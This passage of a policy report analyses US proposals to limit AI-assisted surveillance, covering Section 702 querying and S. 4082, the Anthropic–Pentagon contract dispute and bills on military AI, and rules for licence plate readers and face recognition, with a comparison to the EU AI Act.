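The surveillance court disagreed in 2024, holding that these searches are not separate events and are reasonable because the government's interest in national security outweighs the intrusion. Agencies target only foreigners, must discard irrelevant information about Americans, and need a foreign intelligence purpose for each search. The Texas note argues that this view is more persuasive than the Second Circuit's. A phone can reveal its owner's whole life, but the database contains only the messages that an American exchanged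 with people under surveillance.

That distinction works well for a single search of one database, but it weakens if software can combine Maria's emails with her online posts and the location history the government bought. The record-linking methods researchers tested in 2026 make this cheap.

### The Government Surveillance Reform Act

The main proposal to change these rules is the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4082. Two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren, and two Republicans, Mike Lee and Cynthia Lummis, introduced it on 12 March 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7901, is the companion bill. Rep. Lofgren's office calls the legislation the most comprehensive reform of surveillance law in nearly half a century. It would renew Section 702 until April 2030, with new limits.

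Under the bill's warrant rule, officials could not read the contents of messages that a search for an American, or for anyone in the United States, had returned. The rule applies to reading rather than searching. An agent could still type Maria's address, provided that the search had a foreign intelligence purpose, but would then need a warrant or a FISA court order to open her emails. The bill has four exceptions:

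- A warrant or court order, including an emergency authorisation, already covers the person.
- Someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and there is no time to get an order. The agency must explain itself to the court and Congress within 14 days.
- The person consents.
- The agency uses the messages only to defend against cyberattacks, and reports this within 14 days.

Agencies could not use improperly read messages in any court or investigation unless the attorney general personally approved the use to prevent death or serious injury. They would also have to record every search term, who ran the search and why, and destroy most data about Americans within five years.

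The bill never mentions AI, but it redefines a query to cover searches by "manual or automated means" and searches of smaller datasets drawn from the main one. A search would need a warrant if it used a term associated with an American or if finding information about Americans was a significant purpose. Agencies would also have to attribute any automated search or reading to the official who caused it, so an analyst probably could not avoid the warrant requirement by having a model read the emails and summarize them.

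| What the software does | Court rulings of 2023 and 2024 | S. 4082 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels every message on arrival | Not a query | Probably not a query, since nobody retrieves anything |
| Finds messages that mention Maria | Query, with a written reason | Warrant to read the contents |
| Answers "which Americans are helping this group?" | Probably a query, with a written reason | Probably a warrant to read the contents |
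| Ranks all messages by threat and puts Maria's near the top | Probably a query once an analyst sees the list | Probably no warrant, since the search was not aimed at Americans |

The last row shows the most important gap. An analyst who asks for the most threatening messages in the database has named nobody and may have no particular interest in Americans, yet could read Maria's email without a warrant. The agency would need a warrant only if it then searched for her.

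S. 4082 would bar federal law enforcement agencies from buying personal data about Americans or people in the United States from companies. The ban includes "anonymized" data that someone could reasonably link back to a person, so it would cover more data as AI gets better at making those links. Agencies could still buy information that people had voluntarily made public, except location and biometric data. They also could not get banned data from another agency that had bought it.

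A separate section applies similar limits to intelligence agencies, but lets them acquire a dataset if they cannot reasonably remove Americans' data beforehand. This exception could be large, because a worldwide file of phone locations will usually include some Americans. The agency would have to try to remove their data before using the dataset. Police have a similar exception for mixed files, but would also have to design each search to exclude Americans and destroy, without reading it, any data about Americans that the search returned. State and local police could keep buying data and would only have to publish each year how much they spent, what kinds of data they bought and roughly how many people it covered.

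An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in April would also have banned warrantless searches for Americans' messages.

### Arguments over the warrant rule

Intelligence officials argue that a warrant rule would make Section 702 less useful when speed matters. They credit the programme with stopping terrorist plots, including a planned attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, told Congress in 2023 that a warrant rule would amount to a ban in practice, because agents often search early, before they have probable cause, and because applications take time and staff. Supporters add that the government already holds the messages lawfully.

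Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) replies that the government could probably show probable cause if it had good reason to think an American was involved in a threat, and that the exceptions cover emergencies. The advocacy group also cites a 2023 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the programme's main government watchdog, which found that agencies had not shown that warrantless searches for Americans had "nearly as significant value as the Section 702 program overall". The board has since lost most of its members and cannot issue new reports of this kind.

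The successes that officials cite mostly show the value of collecting foreigners' messages, which S. 4082 would still allow. They are weaker evidence for searching by Americans' names without a warrant, and the board looked for better evidence and did not find it. But its report is three years old, and outsiders cannot check the classified cases.

The exceptions don't fully answer Wray's objection either. Suppose a foreign spy has been emailing an American engineer, and the FBI does not know whether the engineer is a victim or an accomplice. With only a vague tip, agents could learn that the messages existed but might lack the probable cause to read them. They could ask for the engineer's consent, but that would alert an accomplice. S. 4082 would therefore hinder some investigations. Its supporters accept this for the same reason that police need warrants in ordinary cases, even though that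 rule also leaves some crimes unsolved.

### The lapse and the vote on renewal

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress extended it briefly after the Senate rejected a three-year renewal. On 5 June, seven Republicans joined Democrats to block another extension (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The House then failed to pass a short-term extension (ABC News, *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA*, 2026). Many Democrats objected to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026). The law lapsed on 12 June, for the first time since 2008.

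Collection continues because the court had already approved the agencies' procedures, and its orders last until 17 March 2027. Without a renewal by then, agencies would need FISA orders for individual targets to collect messages inside the United States. They could still collect foreigners' messages overseas under Executive Order 12333, which requires no court approval. S. 4082 would apply its warrant rule to searches of that data too.

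Democrats won control of both chambers in November's elections, so supporters of the programme want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. Republican Senator Mike Rounds plans to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that Congress would pass "a very different 702" next year. He and Senator Mark Warner, also a Democrat, both want a renewal this year. Sledge (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that Wyden opposes a renewal without major reforms. Privacy groups want Congress to wait until 2027 (EPIC, *Congress Should Wait Until 2027 to Renew Surveillance Law, Privacy Groups Say*). Delay probably favours the reformers, though the sponsors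 of S. 4082 will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### Pooled records and the Privacy Act

None of these proposals would do much about records that people themselves give the government, such as tax returns and Medicaid claims. The Privacy Act of 1974 governs those records and generally stops a federal agency from disclosing them without the person's consent, with about a dozen exceptions. The broadest covers any "routine use" compatible with the agency's reason for collecting the data, and agencies write their own lists of routine uses. A 1988 amendment requires written agreements before agencies compare certain databases, mainly to check eligibility for benefits. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

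AI creates a problem for the act similar to the one it creates for Section 702. The act applies mainly to a "system of records", a group of records that an agency retrieves by name or another identifier, such as a social security number. If an official asks a model to find "people who recently moved and stopped claiming benefits", nobody has typed an identifier, so the agency could argue that the act does not apply.

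*To Unmake the Surveillance State, Rethink the Privacy Act* (Bloch-Wehba, 2026) calls for wider Privacy Act coverage and independent oversight. Oversight matters because agencies largely police themselves, and people can sue only over misuse they know about. Wyden and other Democratic senators introduced a Privacy Act Modernization Act in 2025 to tighten limits on data sharing, but Congress has not passed it.

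## Banning the military from using AI for mass surveillance

Federal agencies can buy large amounts of data about Americans and search it without a warrant, but a company that supplies AI to them can refuse to let them use its AI for this. Anthropic tried to set such a limit with the Pentagon in early 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with the company, and several Democratic senators wrote bills that would make a similar limit law.

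### The Anthropic dispute

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). He said in a speech that month that the military wanted models without "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*.

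Anthropic ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon proposed contract changes that would have removed these restrictions, and the company refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work. He worried that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and that AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

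According to a report on Newswav, Pentagon official Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that it was illegal anyway. If so, the Pentagon would have given up little by promising not to do it. One explanation is that Hegseth did not want suppliers to restrict lawful operations at all. Another is that the two sides meant different things by "mass surveillance". Tapping every phone in a city without warrants is plainly illegal, but buying the city's phone locations from a broker and having a model analyse them may be legal, since the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency thinks it can buy such data without a warrant. A contract limit matters most for surveillance like this, which the law may allow.

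In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials shut a company out of defence contracts on security grounds. Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, one in California and one in Washington, D.C., according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

The courts have disagreed. In California, a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation, and in August the court ruled that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In Washington, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one on 25 September, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills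 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, so neither limits what the Pentagon can do with another company's model.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute, accepting use for all lawful purposes but adding some limits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, published extra wording in early March that ruled out intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The wording also covered deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies, which was the gap that worried Amodei. But the limit began with "consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids. The words "intentional" and "deliberate" could also allow surveillance that an agency describes as a by-product of something else.

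### Senator Slotkin's bill

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced the first of the bills, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), on 17 March. At a hearing shortly before, she had told Pentagon nominees that there was "really no law" on the military's use of AI. The bill is only a few pages long, and its surveillance ban is two sentences.

The first sentence would bar the Department of Defense from using AI for "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" anyone in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". This would protect foreign visitors but not Americans abroad. The ban would apply to the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which are part of the department, but not to the FBI, the CIA or the immigration agencies. It would cover data from any source, including data that an agency bought, copied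 from public websites or already held, so having obtained the data lawfully would not be enough. The bill's definition of AI, taken from a 2020 law, is broad and would probably include older statistical software as well as language models.

The bill does not define "individualized, articulable legal basis", which is its hardest phrase to interpret. Courts use similar words for the standard that police must meet to stop someone in the street. Police must be able to state specific facts that justify the stop, though fewer than a warrant requires. But a "legal basis" could also mean only a law that authorises the activity. Under either reading, an official would not have to ask a judge or write the reason down.

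The second sentence flatly bans using AI "solely" to monitor or profile activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech, worship and protest, or the lawful exercise of other rights. The word "solely" makes the ban easy to avoid, because an officer who wanted to watch a protest near a base could say that the purpose was also to protect the base. Under the first sentence, the officer would still need a reason for each person.

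The defense secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not its surveillance ban. The bill includes no penalty for breaking the ban, no right to sue and no duty to report surveillance to Congress. Much surveillance work is classified, so a violation might never be discovered.

### Senator Schiff's bill

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a much longer bill on 8 June. Most of the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, concerns weapons, but one section lists uses of AI that the Pentagon would have to give up. Four of them bear directly on surveillance:

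- profiling or tracking people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights;
- inferring someone's religion, race, sexual orientation, immigration status or political identity, among other traits;
- tracking or inferring the location of anyone in the United States, including with bought data, unless a judge has approved it for that person or the law otherwise requires it;
- obtaining Americans' personal data, for payment, from brokers and other third parties.

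These rules are more specific than Slotkin's and in some places stricter. A location search would need a judge's order, and the ban would apply to the "outcome" of using AI as well as its purpose, so an official could not excuse a prohibited result by citing good intentions. The limits would also apply to other federal agencies that receive the data, such as a list of people produced by the Pentagon's AI. This matters because the military can support immigration enforcement and other domestic work.

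Some of the drafting is careless. The ban on inferring political identity is not limited to people in the United States, so read literally, it would stop an analyst from using AI to work out which faction a foreign general belongs to. The ban on combining data from different sources refers to paragraphs that do not exist, presumably by mistake.

A more serious problem is that the bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the surveillance limits. Schiff probably meant to spare things like cargo drones from rules written for weapons. But an AI agent that searches location records by itself is also an autonomous system that is not a weapon, so the Pentagon could argue that the exception covers it. A court might reject that argument because the bill expressly applies the limits to intelligence analysis. If the court accepted it, the ban would not cover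 the most automated surveillance, though it might still cover an analyst who typed each question into a chatbot.

Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a third approach on 2 June. Her bill would restrict domestic surveillance with AI and require senior Pentagon officials to approve "high-consequence" uses, including surveillance, and to notify Congress. No other lawmaker had signed on to the bill when she announced it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

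### What happened in the defence bill

All three senators wanted to put their limits in the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets Pentagon policy. Congress passes one every year, so a provision in it has a far better chance of becoming law than a separate bill. Slotkin told NOTUS in early June that the committee was expected to include the text of the AI Guardrails Act in its first draft, and she took this as a sign of support from both parties.

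The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the defence bill on 10 June. It includes limits on AI, among them a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. However, the committee based these limits mainly on a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Liang reports that they are less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democrats' proposals. Slotkin voted against the defence bill because of the war in Iran, but still claimed credit for "first-ever guardrails" on the Pentagon's use of AI in *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026).

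The House committee's less detailed version told the Pentagon to update its own directive on autonomous systems and military AI. In June, Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee that would have barred the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a police officer did it, or that would violate the Privacy Act. The amendment would also have barred spending on advanced AI that the defense secretary found to pose an unacceptable risk to human control, so it covered both surveillance and a catastrophic risk.

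Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's was still the committee version. Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, and these still differ, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Slotkin's and Schiff's own bills have not left committee, so the senators will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

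### What counts as mass surveillance

American surveillance law does not define "mass surveillance". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defines "electronic surveillance" mostly as intercepting communications or using a device to monitor someone, which does not describe an agency using a model to analyze a file it bought.

Mass surveillance is hard to define by number, for instance as any search that covers more than 10,000 people. If someone breaks into an arms depot at night and an analyst asks a model which phones were nearby, the model might check two million phones and show the analyst twelve. It isn't clear whether the analyst has watched two million people or twelve. An agency could also stay under any limit by splitting one search into many.

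Neither senator's bill relies on numbers, and neither uses the phrase "mass surveillance" in its rules. Slotkin's would require a reason for each person, which rules out most mass surveillance, because nobody has a separate reason to watch a million people. Schiff's would forbid particular kinds of tracking and inference, whether of one person or a million. Three cases show the difference:

1. A Pentagon agency buys six months of phone locations for a city and has a model pick out people who behave unusually near a base.
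2. A model reads public posts about the military and ranks their authors by how hostile they seem.
3. The agency suspects a shipyard engineer of selling secrets and has a model search everything it lawfully holds about the engineer.

| | Bought location data | Public posts | One named suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" policy | Probably allowed | Mostly allowed | Allowed |
| Slotkin's bill | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, with a legal basis |
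| Schiff's bill | Forbidden without a court order for each person | Forbidden if the ranking rests solely on protected speech or infers politics | Allowed, but tracking the engineer's location needs a court order |
| Foushee's amendment | Unclear, because courts have not settled whether police need a warrant | Allowed unless it violates the Privacy Act | Allowed, except for steps that need a warrant |

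The row for Schiff's bill assumes that the exception for autonomous systems does not apply. The Foushee amendment adds the least because it takes its standard from existing law, which leaves the gap for bought data. It might do more about public posts, because the Privacy Act restricts keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for law enforcement.

Slotkin's bill gives the clearest answers in these cases, but it might also forbid things that few people would call mass surveillance. In the depot case, it would stop the analyst, who has no suspect yet and so no reason to look at any particular phone. Schiff's bill would stop the analyst too, since a judge could not approve tracking a person whom nobody has identified. Slotkin's ban could also cover software that watches the Pentagon's own networks for employees who download too many secret files,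 because the software monitors everyone without an individual reason. Congress could allow such software by adding exceptions for the department's own staff and premises. An exception for investigating a specific crime would be harder to write, since it could let an agency search a whole city's movements after a minor theft.

### Who should set the limit

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, thinks it reasonable for a contractor to expect some limits on what the military does with its products, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*. A company can adopt contract limits without waiting for Congress, and it knows better than its customer where its model makes mistakes. But voters did not elect Anthropic, and a commander may not want to depend on a supplier's reading of a disputed phrase during an operation. The appeals court's majority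 accepted a related concern, that a company's influence over its own model can be a security risk.

The events of 2026 suggest a more practical weakness, which is that a contract binds only the company that signs it, and the Pentagon can use another supplier. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to different things, so Americans' protection depends partly on whose model an agency uses. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's defence bill, has a section on adding alternative models to the Pentagon's AI platform, and having more suppliers would make any one company's refusal matter less.

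If the executive sets the limit, officials who know the work can revise the policy quickly, but they can also drop it quickly. Congress has often accepted leaving such decisions to the executive. Last year's defence act, for example, set up a committee of senior Pentagon officials to write policy on advanced AI, according to LawAI, the institute behind the legislators' primer. Hegseth's January order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, and in June the president told the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. Schiff's bill would guard against such changes by holding the Pentagon to its AI ethics principles as they stood on 1 January 2025.

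A statute would bind every supplier and every administration until Congress changed it, and the public could read it. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urges Congress to put one in the defence bill. Opponents can fairly say that Congress is slow, and the drafting errors in Schiff's bill show how easily a detailed ban can forbid too much or too little.

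The case for a statute is still strongest on surveillance, because the disagreement is about what the government may do to its own citizens, and a supplier has no special knowledge of that. The Pentagon's own position also supports a statute. If mass surveillance is already illegal, a clear definition in law would barely restrict the military, and if some of it is legal, Congress should decide whether it stays that way. Contracts could set stricter terms in the meantime. A statute would also need something Slotkin's bill lacks, such as regular reports to Congress or a court that checks the Pentagon's reasons, since the people under surveillance would rarely know enough to complain.

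## Rules for face recognition and licence plate cameras

The bills on Section 702 and the Pentagon would bind federal agencies, but most American police officers work for cities and counties. Two of their main AI tools for finding and following people are licence plate readers and face recognition. State laws on both vary widely, and several bills in Congress would restrict federal use of them or cut off federal money. The European Union bans one police use of face recognition, with exceptions.

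### How a town's cameras join a national network

A licence plate reader photographs passing vehicles and converts each plate into text. Much of the American debate is about Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. Figueroa (2026) reports in *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* that Flock's cameras also record a vehicle's make, model, colour and bumper stickers, and can capture people. Each record includes the time and place. An officer can look up where a particular car has been or search for cars that fit a description, such as a black Dodge Durango.

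The police department that buys the cameras owns the data and decides how long to keep it. Flock's default retention period was 30 days until August 2026, when its chief executive, Garrett Langley, announced a seven-day default in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026). Existing customers keep the period they had already chosen.

The department also chooses who else can search its cameras. According to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), it can share access with one other department, every agency within a set distance or its whole state. It can also join National Lookup, which lets an officer with a complete plate number search the cameras of every department that has joined. If a town council approves ten cameras to catch car thieves and its police then join National Lookup, a detective a thousand miles away can find out when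 a particular car passed the town's school. Thousands of local decisions like this have created a national database without any vote in Congress.

Federal agencies have gained access to licence plate data in several ways. Flock once let federal authorities search local records in a pilot programme, News From The States reports. Since August 2025, the company has kept federal users out of its statewide and nationwide lookups (Flock Safety, 2025). But Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has obtained results through local officers, according to Figueroa, although Flock denies having a contract with ICE. The FBI has also planned to spend $36 million on nationwide plate reader access, according to EPIC (2026).

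In August, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said Flock's network had more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and made over 20 billion scans a month (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns*, 2026). That is roughly two scans a day for every vehicle in the country. On 2 December the company announced that it would lay off about 28% of its staff, after an 18% cut in October, and police misuse has led some cities to cancel contracts (Primack, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*, 2026). Voters in several places rejected the cameras in local referendums in November (Wilkins, *Flock Safety Hits Staff With Massive Layoffs*, 2026).

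### Stalking, wrongful arrests and recovered cars

Officers must give a reason for every Flock search, and the system logs it, but some have still misused the system. Fortune (2026) reported that a *Washington Post* investigation in August found more than 50 officers accused, charged or convicted over misuse of plate readers, some of whom had tracked former partners. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an officer who allegedly searched his girlfriend's plate 124 times and her former boyfriend's 55 times, typing "investigation" as the reason each time. According to Hawley, the case came to light because a private citizen looked up his own plate on a public website, not because Flock's audit systems caught it.

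Langley says that by the end of 2026 every police customer will have to use software that flags abnormal searches, and every search outside an emergency will need a case code. Flock says such reviews have led to the arrest of several officers. The ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* objects that no independent evaluator has tested the software, so nobody knows whether it catches 95% of the officers who misuse the system or 5%.

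The cameras also lead police to innocent people. Lindsey Isaacs of Florida spent 13 days in jail on charges that included three counts of vehicular homicide after a Flock camera photographed her black Dodge Durango about three miles from a fatal crash. A witness had described a maroon Durango. The camera had recorded her car correctly, but investigators relied on the make and model and discounted the colour.

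Estimates of the error rate differ widely. Langley reports fewer than nine errors per million alerts, while Hawley's letter cites a Californian police department where 71% of alerts were wrong and a Los Angeles audit that found 161 mistaken stops in two months. Flock counts only the errors that people reported, so it misses errors in alerts that nobody checked. An alert can also be wrong when the camera reads the plate correctly, for example if police have not removed a recovered car from their list of stolen ones. Neither side's figures come from a random sample of alerts, which would be the simplest way to measure the error rate.

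The evidence of benefit has a similar weakness. Langley says Flock helps solve more than a million crimes a year, and detected over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars in July 2026 alone. In Denver, the FBI and local police used its cameras to find the suspects in a $12 million jewellery robbery. Some of these successes are surely real, since a stolen car is easy to recognise but hard to find by patrolling. But the totals come from the company that sells the cameras, and police might have solved some of the crimes without them.

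Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on the cameras on 23 September. The heads of Flock, Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada did not testify, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). Isaacs described her experience, and an Arizona sheriff, Ross Teeple, said he had ended his contract because the company dismissed his questions about whether its pictures could identify people. Democrat Cory Booker worried that police could track women seeking abortions, and Hawley worried that they could compile a list of people who attend gun shows. Senators from both parties therefore want limits on the database, but the hearing did not produce an agreed bill.

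### Face recognition on immigration agents' phones

Immigration agents can use an app called Mobile Fortify, which the Department of Homeland Security launched in spring 2025, to identify a person standing in front of them. An agent photographs the person's face, and the app searches about 200 million images and returns possible matches, according to Straight Arrow's *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*. ICE had previously used face recognition mainly at ports of entry and in investigations of child sexual exploitation.

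Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that ICE had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times, Vanderbilt Law School reports. According to an internal document, people cannot decline a scan, and the department keeps the images for 15 years, regardless of citizenship. The department says it has "formal privacy oversight" and strict limits on access and use, but a coalition led by EPIC (2025) complained that ICE had never published a privacy assessment specific to the app. A *WIRED* investigation also found that the app's makers did not design it to identify people reliably in the street (beSpacific, *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*).

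Biometric Update reports that a related app serves local police who work with ICE on immigration enforcement. These officers may therefore be able to use federal face recognition even where state or city rules restrict it.

### Bans

The broadest federal bill is H.R. 9800, the Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act, which Tennessee Republican Tim Burchett filed on 21 July 2026. It would ban federal agencies from buying, operating or accessing licence plate readers, face recognition, and tools that identify people by fingerprint, iris, voice or gait. Agencies would have to delete within 30 days any such data they obtained and could not use it in court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Your car is being tracked without a warrant* (2026).

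A ban is easier to enforce than a rule about proper purposes, because nobody has to work out why an officer ran a search. Burchett's bill would still leave a city free to buy cameras with its own money and share the data with other cities. The bill might also reach too far, because it could disrupt the routine identification of people under arrest if courts read the part on fingerprints literally.

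### Warrants

Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, introduced the PRIVACY Act, H.R. 9716, on 15 July with two Republican cosponsors. Federal law enforcement would need a warrant to access or query data from state and local surveillance systems, according to his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces the PRIVACY Act* (2026). The bill would create a "Jurisdictional Wall List" of the technologies it covers, according to its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Rights in Video and Equipment Acquired Discovery Act* (2026). It makes an exception for emergencies and would give agencies 30 days to delete what they obtained, unless it was evidence in a prosecution or a court allowed longer.

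The bill would close the most direct route for the FBI or ICE to get data from a town's cameras, but it would do less about requests between officers. If an immigration agent asks a local detective to look up a plate, the detective needs no warrant to search the town's own system, so the agent might get the answer without accessing the data directly. A court could treat that as federal access, but Congress would do better to settle the question in the bill's text.

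Self's bill also would not limit searches that local police run for their own purposes, such as those in Milwaukee. The Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, has written a model state bill that would generally require a warrant for anyone's location history. Colorado's legislature considered a similar rule, but its sponsors announced in April that it would not advance this year, according to the Institute for Justice (2026). Police argue that they often need the data before they have a suspect. A Michigan bill would address this by exempting active criminal investigations, missing persons and stolen vehicles, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Bill aims to cage Michigan's growing surveillance flock*. Nearly every legitimate search is part of an active investigation, so the warrant rule would apply to few of them.

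### Limits on keeping and sharing data

By September 2023, 23 states had laws on plate readers, according to the Washington Senate Democrats (2026). These laws differ widely on how long police may keep the data. New Hampshire requires police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it leads to an arrest, a citation or a similar result, so they can catch a wanted car as it passes but cannot look up where anyone drove last week. Virginia has allowed 21 days since July 2025, with exceptions for investigations. The ACLU recommends a limit of 48 hours.

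A retention limit protects everyone on the road without requiring anyone to judge an officer's motives, and it reduces what a hacker can steal. How much the limit hinders investigators depends on how old the records they need usually are. Langley's analysis found that when officers search without a full plate, they do so within a week more than 90% of the time. That figure excludes searches for a known plate, which an officer would use to reconstruct a particular person's movements.

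The weak point of storage limits is the exception for evidence. Flock is introducing an "Evidence Mode" that stores selected data for active cases beyond the normal limit. The exception is small if officers can preserve only the records that matter to a case, but the ACLU warns that if every search preserves all its results, the system could keep data about large numbers of people who are not suspected of anything.

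Since 2024, Illinois law has barred out-of-state police from searching the state's cameras in cases involving immigration offences, abortion or gender-affirming care. Flock first asked outside agencies to promise to comply. When it found that some were entering forbidden reasons, it began blocking searches that used certain terms. According to the ACLU, officers learned to type "investigation" or "hehehe" instead.

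Even an honest reason for a search can be hard to classify. A sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, ran a nationwide Flock search for a woman who had given herself an abortion. Following the sheriff's account, Flock says her family feared she was hurt and the officers were looking for a missing person. Police could use the same search to help a patient or to build a case against her, and the log would look much the same either way.

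Rules about who receives the data are easier to check. California does not allow sharing across state borders, so Flock has switched off National Lookup there. In Minnesota, some agencies opened their databases so widely that they received more than 15,000 searches a day in January and February, according to the state's ACLU, quoted in FOX 9's *MN bill seeks to regulate automated license plate readers and data use*. The ACLU says a Minnesota bill, HF 4205, would require a court order or warrant before data left the state. Without an emergency exception, this would slow the pursuit of a kidnapper who crosses a state line. The bill would not stop a Minnesota officer from running a search as a favour for an officer elsewhere.

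Flock, a camera vendor, has a default agreement with police departments that gives it a licence to share plate data, as Stanley (2025) of the ACLU pointed out. A state law that binds only the police could leave that licence in place.

### Conditions on federal money

The *Flock-Off Act* (H.R. 10221, 2026), a U.S. House bill from Kentucky Republican Thomas Massie, would bar federal agencies, states and cities from spending federal funds on cameras that read plates or identify people and send the data to a remote system. They also could not use federal funds to pay for access to another agency's data. Federal agencies would have 180 days to remove cameras bought or run with federal money. States and cities would have the same time to switch theirs off or lose further money from the programme that had paid for them. Any recipient that broke the rule would get nothing more from that programme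 until it had repaid the sum. Toll systems and some cameras within a mile of the border would be exempt.

A police force that pays from its own budget could carry on as before, so the bill might affect poor towns more than rich ones. A condition on other funding would apply more widely. In May 2026, Representatives Scott Perry, a Republican, and Jesús García, a Democrat, proposed a one-sentence amendment to the highway bill that would have barred recipients of federal highway money from using plate readers "for any purpose other than tolling". That money supports about a quarter of the country's public road mileage, according to Slashdot's *A Bipartisan Amendment Would End Police License Plate Tracking Nationwide*, so most states would have had to choose between the cameras and their road budgets. The amendment had no exception for missing children or stolen cars. A bill from Raja Krishnamoorthi,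 an Illinois Democrat, includes those exceptions and would withhold some transport funds from states that failed to ban the readers for other purposes.

The bills by Burchett, Self, Massie and Krishnamoorthi will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

### Accuracy tests

Virginia law requires police face recognition software to have recognised at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The weakness of this measure is that it doesn't count how often the software picks out an innocent person. Software that passes on NIST's photos can also do badly on the pictures that detectives submit.

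Virginia also bars police from using a face recognition match to establish probable cause for a warrant, though a defendant can use one to show innocence. This covers part of the gap, because it addresses the detective's mistake as well as the software's. Legislators could write a similar rule for plate readers, requiring officers to confirm a car's plate and colour before they stop or arrest anyone. Such a rule might have kept Isaacs out of jail.

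### The European Union's ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. The typical case is a camera that compares the faces in a crowd with a watchlist as people walk past. The ban has exceptions for three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
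- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack that is a real and present or foreseeable threat;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

A country's police can use the exceptions only if its parliament has passed a law allowing it, and that law can be stricter than the act. Police must assess the effect on people's rights, register the system and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete everything if they are refused. They must also report each use to the national data protection authority. Nobody may make a decision that harms a person based solely on a match.

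The EU rule combines a ban, a warrant requirement and a reporting duty. Its default is stricter than any American federal rule because police have no permission unless their country grants it. The rule does not cover number plates, which are not biometric data, so networks like Flock's fall under ordinary data protection and police law. Denmark, and to some extent Ireland, are not bound by the ban because of their treaty opt-outs on policing.

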